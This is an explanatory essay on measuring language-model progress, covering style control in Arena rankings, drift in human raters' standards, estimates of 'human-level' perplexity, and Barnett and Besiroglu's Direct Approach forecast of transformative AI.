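Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as what it contains. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for this, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θA − θB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4)))

The z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that their effects are comparable. The software estimates the γ coefficients together with the strengths, so if longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, that advantage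 is included in the length coefficient rather than in the models' scores.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, equivalent to about 43 Elo points for one unit of the rescaled difference, while the largest formatting coefficient was 0.031. The correction changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
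|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus can rank 8th, 10th or 14th depending on which style features the analyst controls for, and it isn't clear that any of these is its "real" rank. LMSYS acknowledges that the data are observational. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard question may give a longer and better answer, in which case controlling for length takes away credit it deserves. Arena still uses style control, but in August 2025 it made the plain formula the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. Even after the correction, the score measures general preference, which depends on accuracy, tone and usefulness as well as coherence.

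### Keeping scores comparable across years

A ranking shows which current models people prefer, but a measure of progress also has to show how far their scores are from those of 2023 models, on a scale that hasn't changed since then.

Machine translation researchers faced this problem more than a decade ago. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) argued that the field's reliance on preference judgements made long-term improvement difficult to track. They instead had crowd workers rate the quality of individual translations, and used the ratings to estimate progress over five years. But direct ratings are comparable across years only if raters keep the same standard, and there is now good evidence that raters' standards change.

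Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, comparing fixed versions of models. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in the early months of the data but showed no trend in 2024. So voters became harsher about the answers while still ranking the models in much the same way.

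New people joining the site account for only part of the change. Individual voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The trend remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. But the data contain no text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways these controls missed.

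Over the same period, the models on the site improved enough that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. But the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so anyone using it to measure progress would have concluded that there was none.

Raters asked "Does this make sense?" also judge against a standard in their heads. That standard might drift less than the one for a good answer, since a plain contradiction was presumably as easy to recognise in 2023 as it is today. But it could still drift, and there are several ways to correct for this.

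One approach is to keep an old model in the comparison as an anchor, with a fixed score. Chen and colleagues set a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 at 1,000 points. An anchor becomes less useful as models improve. A new model that wins 99% of its votes against the anchor is about 800 points ahead, and 1,000 votes then leave a standard error of 55 points, compared with 11 for evenly matched models. Researchers then need comparisons with models of intermediate strength, and each extra comparison adds some error. Companies also withdraw old models, and Arena retires some when a newer version appears.

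A chain of comparisons can also become unreliable when the prompts change. Suppose model B beat A in 2023, when most prompts were small talk, and C beat B in 2026, when many were about programming. Adding the two leads gives a sensible estimate of C's lead over A only if B was about as strong, relative to the others, on both kinds of prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that as prompts shift and models retire, old comparisons stop representing current performance.

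Arena's new source of votes in 2026 is an example of such a shift. The converted chats contain longer and harder requests, with more programming, and Arena warned that some scores would move slightly as it added them, even though the models hadn't changed. A chart that joins scores from old copies of the leaderboard would mix changes like this with real progress. It is safer to refit all the votes together, although this doesn't remove the effect of different prompts.

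Keeping a fixed set of prompts removes it, but the prompts gradually stop resembling what people ask and, like benchmark questions, can leak into training data.

Researchers can also have new raters judge old outputs, without access to the old model. If raters called 80% of a stored set of replies sensible in 2024 and only 72% in 2026, the drop must come from the raters, since the replies are the same. Chen and colleagues tested a related correction. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly shift in standards from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. They suggest that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter anchor. The correction assumes that standards have changed about equally for all texts, but raters' standards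 may have risen more for the clumsy replies of 2020 than for polished recent ones.

An automated judge is another option. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with reward models, which are programs that score answers, based on its users' past preferences. If nobody retrained such a program, its standard would stay the same, but so would the tastes and blind spots it took from those users.

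### What a point is worth

Even on a well-anchored scale, it is unclear how much better a model has become when it gains, say, 100 points. Critics raise the same objection to charts of benchmark scores. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, so the choice of tasks determines how much improvement each point represents. If sixty problems in a test all depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick will appear to improve sharply. A more important advance may barely raise the score because few of the tasks need it. Such a score can still rank models roughly or show that one has passed a milestone. But a change in the chart's slope, or a claim that models are halfway to human level, may reflect only the choice of tasks. These critics would rather show people outputs from an old and a new model side by side.

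The objection also applies to human ratings. Suppose that the share of a model's replies that raters call sensible rises from 50% to 73% to 88% over two years. In percentage points, progress has slowed from 23 points a year to 15. In log-odds, the units of the Bradley–Terry strengths, the same figures are roughly 0, 1 and 2, so progress has been steady. The choice of scale also affects the forecast, and the ratings alone don't determine which scale to use. People scored 97% for sensibleness in the Meena tests. At 15 percentage points a year, the model would reach that level in about seven months, but at one unit of log-odds a year, it would take about eighteen.

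One reply is that some scales have more natural units than others. The time a person would need to do the tasks a model can do has a meaning outside the test. Elo points are somewhat natural units too, since each one stands for a fixed change in the odds that voters prefer one model to another. But those odds depend on how many voters notice a difference, not on how much it matters. A trivial improvement that everyone sees can produce a very large lead. A model that stops contradicting itself over twenty pages may gain almost nothing if voters read only the first page.

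Combining many tests may partly cancel out their distortions, but the tests are not independent. Their designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark and that happen to separate the models available at the time, so twenty benchmarks may provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

Comparing sample outputs also has weaknesses. Whoever picks the samples can easily pick flattering ones, and a handful of texts will usually miss an error that occurs once in a hundred replies. Pairwise voting repeats a side-by-side comparison often enough to deal with both problems, but it doesn't record why people preferred the newer text. A research team could recover some of that information by choosing twenty prompts in advance and publishing every model's answers to them next to its score. Readers could then check whether a 100-point gain came from fewer contradictions or from tidier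 bullet points.

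## Estimating human level from ratings of machine-written sentences

Ratings can show how close models are to human level only if we know where human level lies on the scale. In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (2017), Shen, Oualil and colleagues tried to locate it. They had people rate sentences completed by 24 language models, and estimated from the results that a model would need a perplexity as low as 12 for its sentences to pass as human. Other writers later cited this number as human perplexity, although the experiment gives it little support.

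### How the experiment worked

Shen and colleagues trained their models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of English newspaper text. The simplest was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it by counting how often each three-word sequence occurs. The most advanced were LSTMs, neural networks that can carry information forward from much earlier words.

The team then took 400 newspaper sentences that no model had seen, kept the first eight words of each, and had every model write the rest. The software always added the most probable next word, until the sentence ended or reached a limit of 50 words. Given the opening "Wednesday was the first day at school for", the trigram model continued with "the first time in the first time in the" and kept going, while an LSTM wrote about "the school's president". The original sentence went on to name a set of quadruplets.

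On the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower, 288 native English speakers rated the machine-written and original sentences in random order. They knew that either a person or a machine had written everything after the eighth word. They could choose 0 ("clearly unhuman"), 1 ("slightly unhuman"), 2 ("slightly human") or 3 ("clearly human"), with no neutral option. At least three people rated each sentence, and the team kept the most common rating.

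A model's score is the number of its sentences judged clearly human divided by the number judged clearly unhuman. A selection of the results:

| Writer | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | 112.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-gram model (uses the previous four words) | 73.7 | 0.60 |
| Basic recurrent network | 45.7 | 2.08 |
| Best LSTM | 33.6 | 3.51 |
| Newspaper journalists | 12.0 (estimated) | 7.95 |

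The first four perplexities are measurements. To estimate the last one, Shen and colleagues plotted the scores against the logarithm of perplexity and fitted a cubic curve (a + bx + cx² + dx³). They extended the curve past the best LSTM until it reached the journalists' score of 7.95, at a perplexity of 12. They reported an adjusted R² of 0.953, which includes a penalty for the number of terms in the curve.

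They also concluded that language models needed "about 10 to 20 more years of research" to reach human performance, which would mean between 2027 and 2037. Their charts mark the year in which each type of model first appeared, but the paper contains no calculation that leads to these dates. The team called the experiment preliminary and described its estimate of human performance as a lower bound, since a perfect model should do at least this well.

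### Why the figure of 12 is fragile

Raters called real newspaper sentences clearly unhuman about once for every eight times they called them clearly human. Shen and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar content, professional terms and odd formatting left by their software. The human score therefore depends on how tidy the text was and how suspicious the raters were, and small changes in either would shift it substantially.

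The published table lists every model's perplexity and score, so anyone can refit the curve. A cubic fitted to the 24 models reaches 7.95 at a perplexity of about 15 rather than 12. The next table shows where human level would fall on the same curve if raters had made more or fewer mistakes about the real sentences. Like the score, the table includes only clear verdicts.

| Share of real sentences called "clearly unhuman" | Human score | Perplexity at human level |
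|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 27 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 20 |
| 11% (the actual result) | 7.95 | 15 |
| 5% | 19 | 5 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 99 | below 1 |

The last row is impossible, because a model with a perplexity of 1 already predicts every word with certainty. So if the raters had been nearly perfect at recognising human writing, the method would have required a model that does better than perfect prediction. Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. Even if all 400 verdicts on the real sentences had been clear, only about 45 would have been "clearly unhuman", and the 95% interval for the score would run from about 6 to 11. This corresponds to perplexities from about 20 down to 11 on the refitted curve.

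The curve also has no data between perplexities of 33.6 and 12, and a cubic can bend sharply outside the range of its data. One LSTM had a perplexity of 35.9 but scored only 1.54, far below models with similar perplexities. Refitted without that model, the curve reaches human level at a perplexity of about 19.

The published adjusted R² of 0.953 is also puzzling. The value is 0.86 for the 24 models alone, but 0.953 when the estimated human point is included. This may be a coincidence, but if Shen and colleagues did include that point, the fit was partly circular, because they needed the curve to find the point's perplexity.

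Leaving out the two middle ratings loses information too. Suppose raters call 320 of one model's sentences clearly human and 80 clearly unhuman. For another model, they call 40 clearly human and 10 clearly unhuman, and are unsure about the other 350. Both models score 4. Shen and colleagues say the numbers of middle ratings were similar for all their models, so leaving them out probably had little effect on the comparison of the 24 models. It could matter more for a later model whose sentences are mostly plausible but dull.

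Finally, the test covers only the second half of a single sentence, so a model can pass it without keeping a story consistent from one paragraph to the next. Epoch AI later tried to address this limitation by studying how long a text can be and still pass as human.

The number spread despite these problems. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, trace a common comparison to a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, who put a human perplexity of 12 next to 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The two figures come from different collections of text, which Shlegeris and colleagues consider a small problem. They reject the human figure mainly because Shen and colleagues extrapolated so far to get it.

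### Barnett's forecast for the mid-2020s

In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Barnett tried to estimate when models would reach human level by extending the trend in perplexity itself. He cited Shen and colleagues, and a similar correlation Google found for its chatbot Meena, as evidence that perplexity tracks what people think of a model's writing. But he took his threshold for human level from Claude Shannon.

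Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Shen and colleagues used a Shannon estimate of 0.648 bits. With an average word length of 5.5 characters, this gives a word-level perplexity of 2 to the power of 0.648 × 5.5, or 11.8, which they noted agreed with their own estimate of 12. But Shannon's whole range corresponds to perplexities from about 10 to 142, which makes the agreement less impressive.

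Barnett defined human level as the point where a model's cross-entropy equals the entropy of English, so that its KL divergence from human text is zero. He acknowledged that such a model would technically be superhuman. He then collected record results on eight text-prediction benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's results, and calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character. His first method used one data point per record. The second used the current record every 14 days, which gives more weight to records that stood longer.

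| Benchmark | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, predicting words | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, predicting characters | November 2034 | April 2035 |

The first method gave a median date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024 across all eight benchmarks. Barnett's headline forecast was the mid-2020s, "with substantial uncertainty". The spread of dates justifies that uncertainty, since even the two versions of Penn Treebank, a single collection of text, gave dates more than ten years apart.

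Barnett acknowledged that the forecast was not his considered view, that he had applied linear regression "blindly", and that he hadn't measured the entropy of each benchmark's text. The last omission matters because a straight line will eventually cross any threshold, but no model's cross-entropy can fall below the entropy of the text. As models approach that floor, progress has to slow down. If a benchmark's floor is a little below 0.6 bits per character, the straight line gives too early a date for reaching 0.6. If the floor is above 0.6, no model will ever reach it.

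He defended the choice of measure more confidently, writing that "there's no way to Goodhart perplexity" except by cheating in ways that are easy to detect. He thought that a model that predicts English very well is almost by definition a good language model. This argument is more convincing for perplexity than for an exam with an answer key, since a model can't lower its perplexity on unseen text with a flattering tone or tidy formatting.

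A language model may have seen the test text during training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which had a perplexity of 7.16 on WikiText-103, compared with 7.75 for its predecessor Gopher. Its developers warned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data, so leaked test text might have improved the result, and they gave more weight to other tests. Such cheating is not easy to detect if even the developers can't tell how much of an improvement comes from leakage. Barnett thought that results obtained with extra training data should plausibly count as cheating, but he left them in his data.

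Critics of such forecasts raised a different objection in forum debates at around the same time. They accepted that perplexity fell smoothly and predictably, but argued that the trend was very little help in predicting the abilities people care about. GPT-3's perplexity was only a year or two ahead of the trend, yet nobody had used the trend to predict that GPT-3 would pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Nor could anyone say how low perplexity must fall before a model can hack computers, or how much money the next small improvement would be worth.

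Defenders replied that researchers routinely measure how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks, and that the relation is often smooth, as it was for Meena's ratings. They also thought it suspicious that the supposed sudden jumps were always in things that are hard to measure, and asked the critics to predict the next one.

The defenders are right about tasks that models can already do to some extent, since researchers can plot the scores and extrapolate. Researchers can't yet do this for tasks that every model still fails completely, which include many of the ones the critics were worried about.

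### People are poor at predicting the next word

"Human-level perplexity" can mean how well a person predicts text, or how low a model's perplexity must be before its own writing passes as human. Shen and colleagues estimated the second. The first is very easy for a model to reach.

Shlegeris and colleagues set up an online game in which 60 people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

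Some of the gap arose because the players had not studied how the software splits text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Shen and colleagues had estimated that a human-level model would guess 40.5% of next words correctly. People may fall well short of that too, though the texts and units differ.

Measuring a person's perplexity is harder, because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people two candidates at a time, the true next token and one chosen by GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was to be the right one. These answers give relative probabilities, and with enough of them one can calculate the absolute probability a person gives the true token. If only three tokens were possible, and a person thought one wrong token was half as likely as the right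 one and the other a quarter as likely, their probability for the right one would be 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or about 57%.

People did worse than GPT-2 small by this method too. The result is less certain than the guessing game's because the method penalises people who express their confidence badly, some players found the scoring confusing, and the interface offered only eleven levels of confidence. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high, but that they cannot measure it precisely.

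Yet in 2022 people still wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting and writing are different tasks. A predictor has to give the right probability to every plausible continuation, including a rare surname or one of two equally good spellings, while a writer needs only one continuation that makes sense. Readers judging coherence hardly notice most of the details that help a model predict, so a model can get much better at prediction by learning these details and still produce incoherent plots.

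Reading researchers have found the same difference. They use language models to estimate how predictable each word in a text is, and compare the estimates with how long people take to read that word. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), improvements in prediction at first brought the estimates closer to human reading times, but today's best models predict words better than people do, partly because their memory far exceeds a reader's, and so their estimates match reading times less well.

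### Where perplexity and coherence part

Researchers also use perplexity to score texts instead of models. They measure how well one model predicts each text, as a quick indication of the text's quality. But very bad writing can have low perplexity.

Repetition is the simplest case. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that perplexity fell when the experimenters added meaningless repeated phrases to sentences. They also repeated whole texts two, three and four times. Suppose a 20-word sentence has an average surprise of 5 bits per word, and so a perplexity of 32. If the sentence is repeated, the model can largely predict the second copy from the first, and the surprise there is perhaps 0.5 bits per word. The overall average falls to 2.75 bits and the perplexity to about 7, although any reader would find the text worse.

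A model that always picks probable words can fall into this kind of loop by itself, as the trigram model did with "the first time in the first time". In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowd workers rated 100 sentences of varying likelihood under a language model. Their ratings mostly rose with likelihood but fell beyond a certain point, so the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor. The paper calls this the "likelihood trap".

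More recent ratings follow the same pattern. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) cites human quality ratings on a five-point scale, in which human-written text averaged 3.26 and text from beam search, a method that compares several candidate texts to look for the most probable one overall, averaged 2.00. Other ways of choosing words do better partly because they avoid the most probable text.

This further weakens the 2017 experiment, whose models also generated text by always choosing the most probable word. Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better text when it is generated this way. The trend might have levelled off or reversed as models improved, and a curve fitted to weaker models couldn't have shown that.

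Low perplexity can also hide a serious mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts incorrectly but with very low perplexity. Suppose a model gives 99.9% probability to the right token at 999 places in a text and 1% at one other. Its perplexity is about 1.006, which is almost perfect, but that one token might be the answer to the question the text was about. The proof doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary writing. The same paper describes earlier experiments in which models kept a low perplexity on long documents even when they couldn't access the relevant information.

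### How the two forecasts turned out

Shen and colleagues' forecast is best graded by whether readers can tell a model's short newspaper text from a journalist's, since that is closest to their own test. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a modern model. But by 2020, people did little better than guessing when they tried to distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones, and those articles were much longer than half a sentence. On this test, models reached human level about three years after the forecast, much sooner than the ten to twenty years Shen and colleagues had expected.

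Perplexity itself would be a stricter test, but published results don't show whether any model has reached 12 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The best perplexities in *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) and *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) are between 21 and 23. These come from models with roughly 100 million parameters, which were trained to compare methods and split the text into different units from the ones Shen and colleagues used. They are weak evidence of what the largest current models would score.

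How accurate Barnett's forecast was depends on what "human level" means. By his own threshold of 0.6 bits per character, he did well on at least one benchmark. For the word lengths he cites, 5.1 to 5.6 characters, that threshold corresponds to a perplexity of about 8 to 10. Chinchilla scored 7.16, below that range, on WikiText-103 in March 2022, between his two dates for that benchmark, though leakage may have lowered its perplexity.

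But Chinchilla wasn't a human-level model in any ordinary sense. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Crossing the perplexity threshold was therefore a poor indicator of how far the model remained below human performance.

If the test is instead whether a model can write a page that reads as well as a person's, the mid-2020s look about right, or even a little late. Barnett also suggested that human-level language models could automate most non-physical work. By that standard, it is still unclear in October 2026 whether the date was right.

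Even where the date was accurate, it is weak evidence for the method. Chatbots improved partly through later training on scored answers, and a trend in perplexity doesn't measure the effect of that training. An average of dates ranging from 2021 to 2035 can also be close to the right year by luck.

Forecasting performance on a specific task would have avoided having to interpret perplexity, but it wasn't necessarily more accurate. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best model would score 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022.

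## Measuring progress by how long a text can pass as human

The half-sentences in Shen and colleagues' experiment were too short to test coherence over a page or a chapter. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had used perplexity to forecast human-level text the year before, suggested testing it with a game in which people read whole articles, some real and some generated, and try to tell which are which. If they can't reliably tell them apart, the model writes at human level by this measure. A year later, he and a colleague based a forecast of advanced AI on a similar idea, using the amount of text a judge needs to recognise a machine.

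### A guessing game with whole articles

Barnett proposed the game in an online debate about Shlegeris and colleagues' finding that even small language models predict the next token better than people. He accepted the finding but thought it concerned the wrong task. He argued that if an expert and a model each wrote an article, the expert's would be far more plausible as an internet article, because people write what is on the internet. The model would probably become incoherent and produce something no person would write, but its next-token scores would barely reflect this.

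Barnett saw no good way to measure the difference between human and machine writing automatically. A new article doesn't appear in any existing collection, so its frequency there is zero whoever wrote it. A second language model could estimate how probable the article is, but it would tend to favour machine writing because it is also bad at detecting when a text stops being coherent. Human judges should notice this, so he proposed using them.

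Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that human performance is perfect by definition in this game. If the task is to produce what people produce, a model can at best match them. This limit matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know when models will catch up, but the game can't measure any progress beyond that point.

Shah also doubted that he could pass the test himself. A judge who learned from experience would notice the peculiarities of his style and his failure to imitate the habits of internet writing, although neither has much to do with ability. He thought it more reasonable to ask when models would beat people at the game, though a human judge would still give people an advantage. Barnett answered that the target could be narrower than the whole internet, such as books or even Shah's own articles. That would deal with the unfamiliar habits but make the peculiarities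 of style a bigger problem, since a model could at best match Shah at writing his own articles.

### From prediction error to length of text

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed the idea into a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. Its central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as good as the expert, because any shortcoming would reveal the difference. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, as when a program plays Go extremely well in a style that no human player would use. The method therefore estimates an upper bound on the computing power a model needs, since there may be ways to become competent that take less computing power than imitating people.

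Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's "k-performance" as the average amount of output a judge needs to recognise the model. They give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For writing, output is measured in tokens, and the forecaster has to choose a horizon, the length over which the text must pass as human. Barnett suggested the length of a scientific paper, assuming that a model able to write convincing papers could do much of the thinking behind them.

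The method connects this length to prediction error through a sequential test, in which a judge collects evidence until they are confident enough to stop. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write each token. The judge starts at even odds and, after each token, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. At 90% confidence, the judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in favor of either people or the model.

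The kettle example from the first section, in which a model gave equal probability to four words that people use with different frequencies, shows how the evidence accumulates. Suppose the judge sees several independent completions from the same source. People use "boiling" twice as often as the model does, so each "boiling" doubles the odds that a person wrote the completions. Each "empty" or "broken" doubles the odds that the model wrote them, and "on" leaves the odds unchanged. On average, each word adds 0.25 bits of evidence for the right answer, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

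Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation uses natural logarithms, which measure evidence in nats instead of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9, or 2.20 nats. A judge who stops there will be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the average evidence for the right answer is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. This gives a simple formula:

average number of tokens ≈ 1.76 / (KL divergence in nats per token)

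In the kettle example, 0.25 bits is about 0.17 nats, so the formula gives about 10 words. The exact answer is 14, because the odds jump from 8:1 to 16:1, while the formula assumes that the judge stops at exactly 9:1.

Human judges need more text than an ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, which divides the evidence before the judge adds it:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(probability ratio) / slowdown

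With a slowdown of 10, the judge needs ten times as many tokens. They treat this judge as equivalent to one who notices only a tenth of the evidence but weighs that tenth correctly, because both learn at the same average rate.

### How much text would give Chinchilla away

The remaining ingredient is the model's KL divergence from human text. Researchers can estimate this from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the resources used in training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fitted one to more than 400 models:

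L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, leaving E, the error that scaling would not remove. If E is the true entropy of the text, the other two terms add up to the KL divergence.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the second term is 0.083 and the third 0.163. They add up to a gap of about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about 1.76/0.247 ≈ 7 tokens, or roughly five words, to recognise Chinchilla.

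These constants have problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Much of the mismatch came from rounding, since a more precise value of β, 0.2849, was in the paper's source file. The software that fitted the formula had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The choice of constants changes the estimates for Chinchilla considerably:

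| Constants | Gap (nats per token) | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.247 | 7 tokens | 71 tokens | 356 tokens |
| Published, unrounded | 0.227 | 8 tokens | 77 tokens | 386 tokens |
| 2024 refit | 0.157 | 11 tokens | 112 tokens | 561 tokens |

The rounded values still appear, for example in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The description of Epoch AI's own forecasting model gives A as 306, perhaps a misprint for 406.

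A more serious difficulty is that the gap depends on E, which nobody can observe. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's gap. The error matters more for better models because their gaps are smaller. To pass as human for the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, a model facing a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need a gap of only 0.016 nats. The standard error of E is about twice as large, so measuring the model's cross-entropy couldn't establish that its gap was this small.

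### From a guess about coherence to a date

Barnett explained in *A proposed method for forecasting AI* how readers could choose their own slowdown factor by estimating the length over which Chinchilla can reason coherently about 90% of the time. Somebody who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. They can then work out how much training compute a model needs before its text can pass as human over the length of a scientific paper. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

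The table below applies this method to a 5,600-token paper, assuming developers split compute optimally between model size and data.

| Length over which Chinchilla is coherent | Slowdown (published constants / refit) | Compute needed, published constants | Compute needed, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens | 10 / 6 | 10³⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 350 tokens | 49 / 31 | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
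| 1,750 tokens | 245 / 156 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With the published constants, changing the guess from 70 tokens to 350 reduces the compute estimate by a factor of about 35,000. The slowdown factor cancels out, because the reader divides their guess by seven to find it and the later calculation multiplies by seven again. The 90% confidence level cancels out too. The result depends only on the scaling law and on how many times longer the paper is than the text Chinchilla can manage. If the paper is 16 times longer, the gap has to become 16 times smaller. The sequential test makes the estimate look more objective than it is, because the estimate still depends mostly on a guess about coherence.

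The length of text that can pass as human also grows very slowly with compute under this scaling law. Making it ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute with the published constants, and about 400,000 times as much with the refit. Barnett's central estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. He considered 10⁴⁰ FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound.

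Turning compute into a date requires further assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. A commenter put Barnett's central range into a separate model of AI development and got dates between 2029 and 2044. When they assumed faster returns from software research, the range became 2027 to 2033. Another commenter judged that ChatGPT could write a convincing tweet and very probably a short blog post, and chose a slowdown of 25 to 75. This moved their median date only from 2041 to 2042.

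In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive version of the forecast, with values for the slowdown factor and the horizon taken from a poll of its staff. The median slowdown was 53, the 15th percentile was about 10, and the 85th percentile was 290. The horizon had an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000, several times the length of an average paper.

With these and its other default settings, the model gave a median date of 2036, according to an analysis by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. When they replaced the assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, the median moved to 2052 using the experts' forecasts and to 2065 using those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Growth in spending, which is unrelated to writing quality, made the most difference.

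The tournament participants didn't believe these outputs either. With the superforecasters' figures, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI as causing a year of more than 15% economic growth. That may be harder to reach than the model's threshold, but it hardly explains the whole difference.

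Epoch AI's page now shows a median of 2029, after several revisions. A revision in July 2023 accounted for the method producing an upper bound. It multiplied each compute estimate's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in powers of ten, by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 10³² became 10³⁰. The largest training run at the time used about 10²⁵ FLOP. The direction of this change makes sense, but the five-sevenths is a judgement, and it reduces some estimates a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI also says that the results don't represent its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

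In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, tried other values for the slowdown and the horizon. It found that values it considered reasonable could move the median a few decades later. It also ran an earlier version of the calculation with the refitted scaling law, which corrected a curve-fitting error from 2022. This brought the expected arrival of transformative AI forward without any new evidence about what models could write.

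### Where the method is most open to doubt

The weakest step may be the move from an ideal judge to a human judge. If an ideal judge can't distinguish a paper from an expert's, the paper has no detectable flaws, but a human judge may be satisfied with a paper that contains an invented result or a broken proof. This is close to Shah's objection that a model might fool people and still write something inhuman. Yet under the slowdown factor, the human judge's weakness becomes a reason to expect competence sooner. Convergence Analysis defends this by arguing that AI becomes transformative when its work is good enough for people, not for ideal statisticians. That may be true of advertising copy, but a drug that seems promising to reviewers still has to work in patients.

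The method also needs a much more precise description of who is judging and with what help. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to have various tools or unlimited time. Good detection software could bring the slowdown close to 1, and with the published constants, reducing the slowdown from 50 to 1 multiplies the compute estimate by about a hundred billion.

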